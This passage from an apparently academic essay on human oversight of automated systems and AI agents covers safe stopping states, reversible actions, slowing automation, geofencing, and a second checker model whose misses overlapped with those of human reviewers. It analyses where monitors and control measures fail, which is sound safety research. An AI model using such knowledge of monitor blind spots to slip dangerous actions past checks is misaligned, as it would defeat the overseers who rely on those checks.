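To check tracing, the examiners could separately ask the operator, the plant manager and the agent's supplier what the agent can't do and who should answer for it. If the supplier knows that the agent handles faulty sensors badly but leaves the plant to deal with it, and the manager has never heard of the problem, the waterworks has the same gap as the programmers and commanders. The answers and test results would also matter after an accident. *Human-controllable AI* suggests that accountability becomes clearer if people can prove that they met their reasonable duties of control. An operator who had never been able to pass the test could use the results to show that the duty wasn't reasonable.

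### When nobody can take over

The waterworks operator can set the chlorine dose by hand, but nobody can take over from a coding agent that writes more code in a day than its supervisors can read. For such systems, recovery has to mean stopping the harm, even if no human can finish the system's task.

Stopping in a safe state, as Article 14 requires, is one way to do that. A car can pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a bank's accounts to a new database might leave some customers in neither database. Designers therefore have to build a safe state for each stage of the work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly suggest that a system should move to a fallback state when the human can no longer control it.

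Reversible actions make this easier, because an engineer can restore yesterday's version of a program without understanding today's. Somebody still has to notice the problem while the old version exists, and some actions, such as sending an email or leaking data, can't be undone. The experimental support is indirect, because Zhou and colleagues' test of regular checks measured the time they saved rather than the harm they prevented.

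People may also cope better if the machine works more slowly or gives more notice. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, more automation made students slower to resolve missed conflicts but didn't significantly reduce how many they resolved, so extra time can make up for a slow start. Extra time doesn't help people who aren't expecting an error, such as the Volvo drivers who saw the obstacle and waited for the car to act. Slowing the machine also gives up some of the benefit of automation, which an army or a company with fast competitors may refuse to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgment armies think they need.

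An independent check has the best experimental support, at least for catching dangerous actions, because the second model in Anthropic's test blocked far more of them than people did. Two checks work well together only if they miss different things:

share missed by both = share missed by A × share missed by B

This formula holds if the model's misses and people's misses are unrelated, but here they were related. People caught six of the about 116 commands that the second model let through, whereas they would have caught about 16 at their overall rate. The two-person rule in Article 14 has the same weakness, since the same misleading image may fool both officials.

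Adding a second model to check the first improves safety but does not necessarily make anyone more able to intervene. The combination meets the tracing condition only if someone knows what the checker tends to miss and accepts responsibility for relying on it.

The remaining option is to limit what the machine may do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend *geofencing*, which keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area, and *envelope protection*, which stops pilots from giving commands that would take an aircraft outside its safe limits. Changing the surroundings can have the same effect. For example, a car that can't deal safely with cyclists could be confined to lanes without them.

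The evidence on sandboxes for AI agents shows only that they reduce permission requests, not how much harm they prevent. Yan's experiment suggests that limits work poorly when they lead to another request for approval. Fixed limits avoid this problem but are hard to write for moral questions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the moral boundaries will stay blurred and want people to decide when to depart from them, which again requires a competent overseer.

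Slower operation and narrower limits make the machine safer partly by trading away some of its autonomy. Reversible actions and independent checks can leave its autonomy almost unchanged, so they are the more promising substitutes on the two-dimensional view. However, nobody has tested whether they preserve people's ability to stop a highly autonomous agent over months of use.

People sometimes accept a machine with no manual fallback, such as a pacemaker. A patient can't take over from it, and no cardiologist could do its job by hand day and night. But a pacemaker does one narrow job, doctors check it regularly, and its manufacturer can test it against most of the conditions it will meet. A coding agent may do a different job every hour, and its owner can't test it on all of them in advance.
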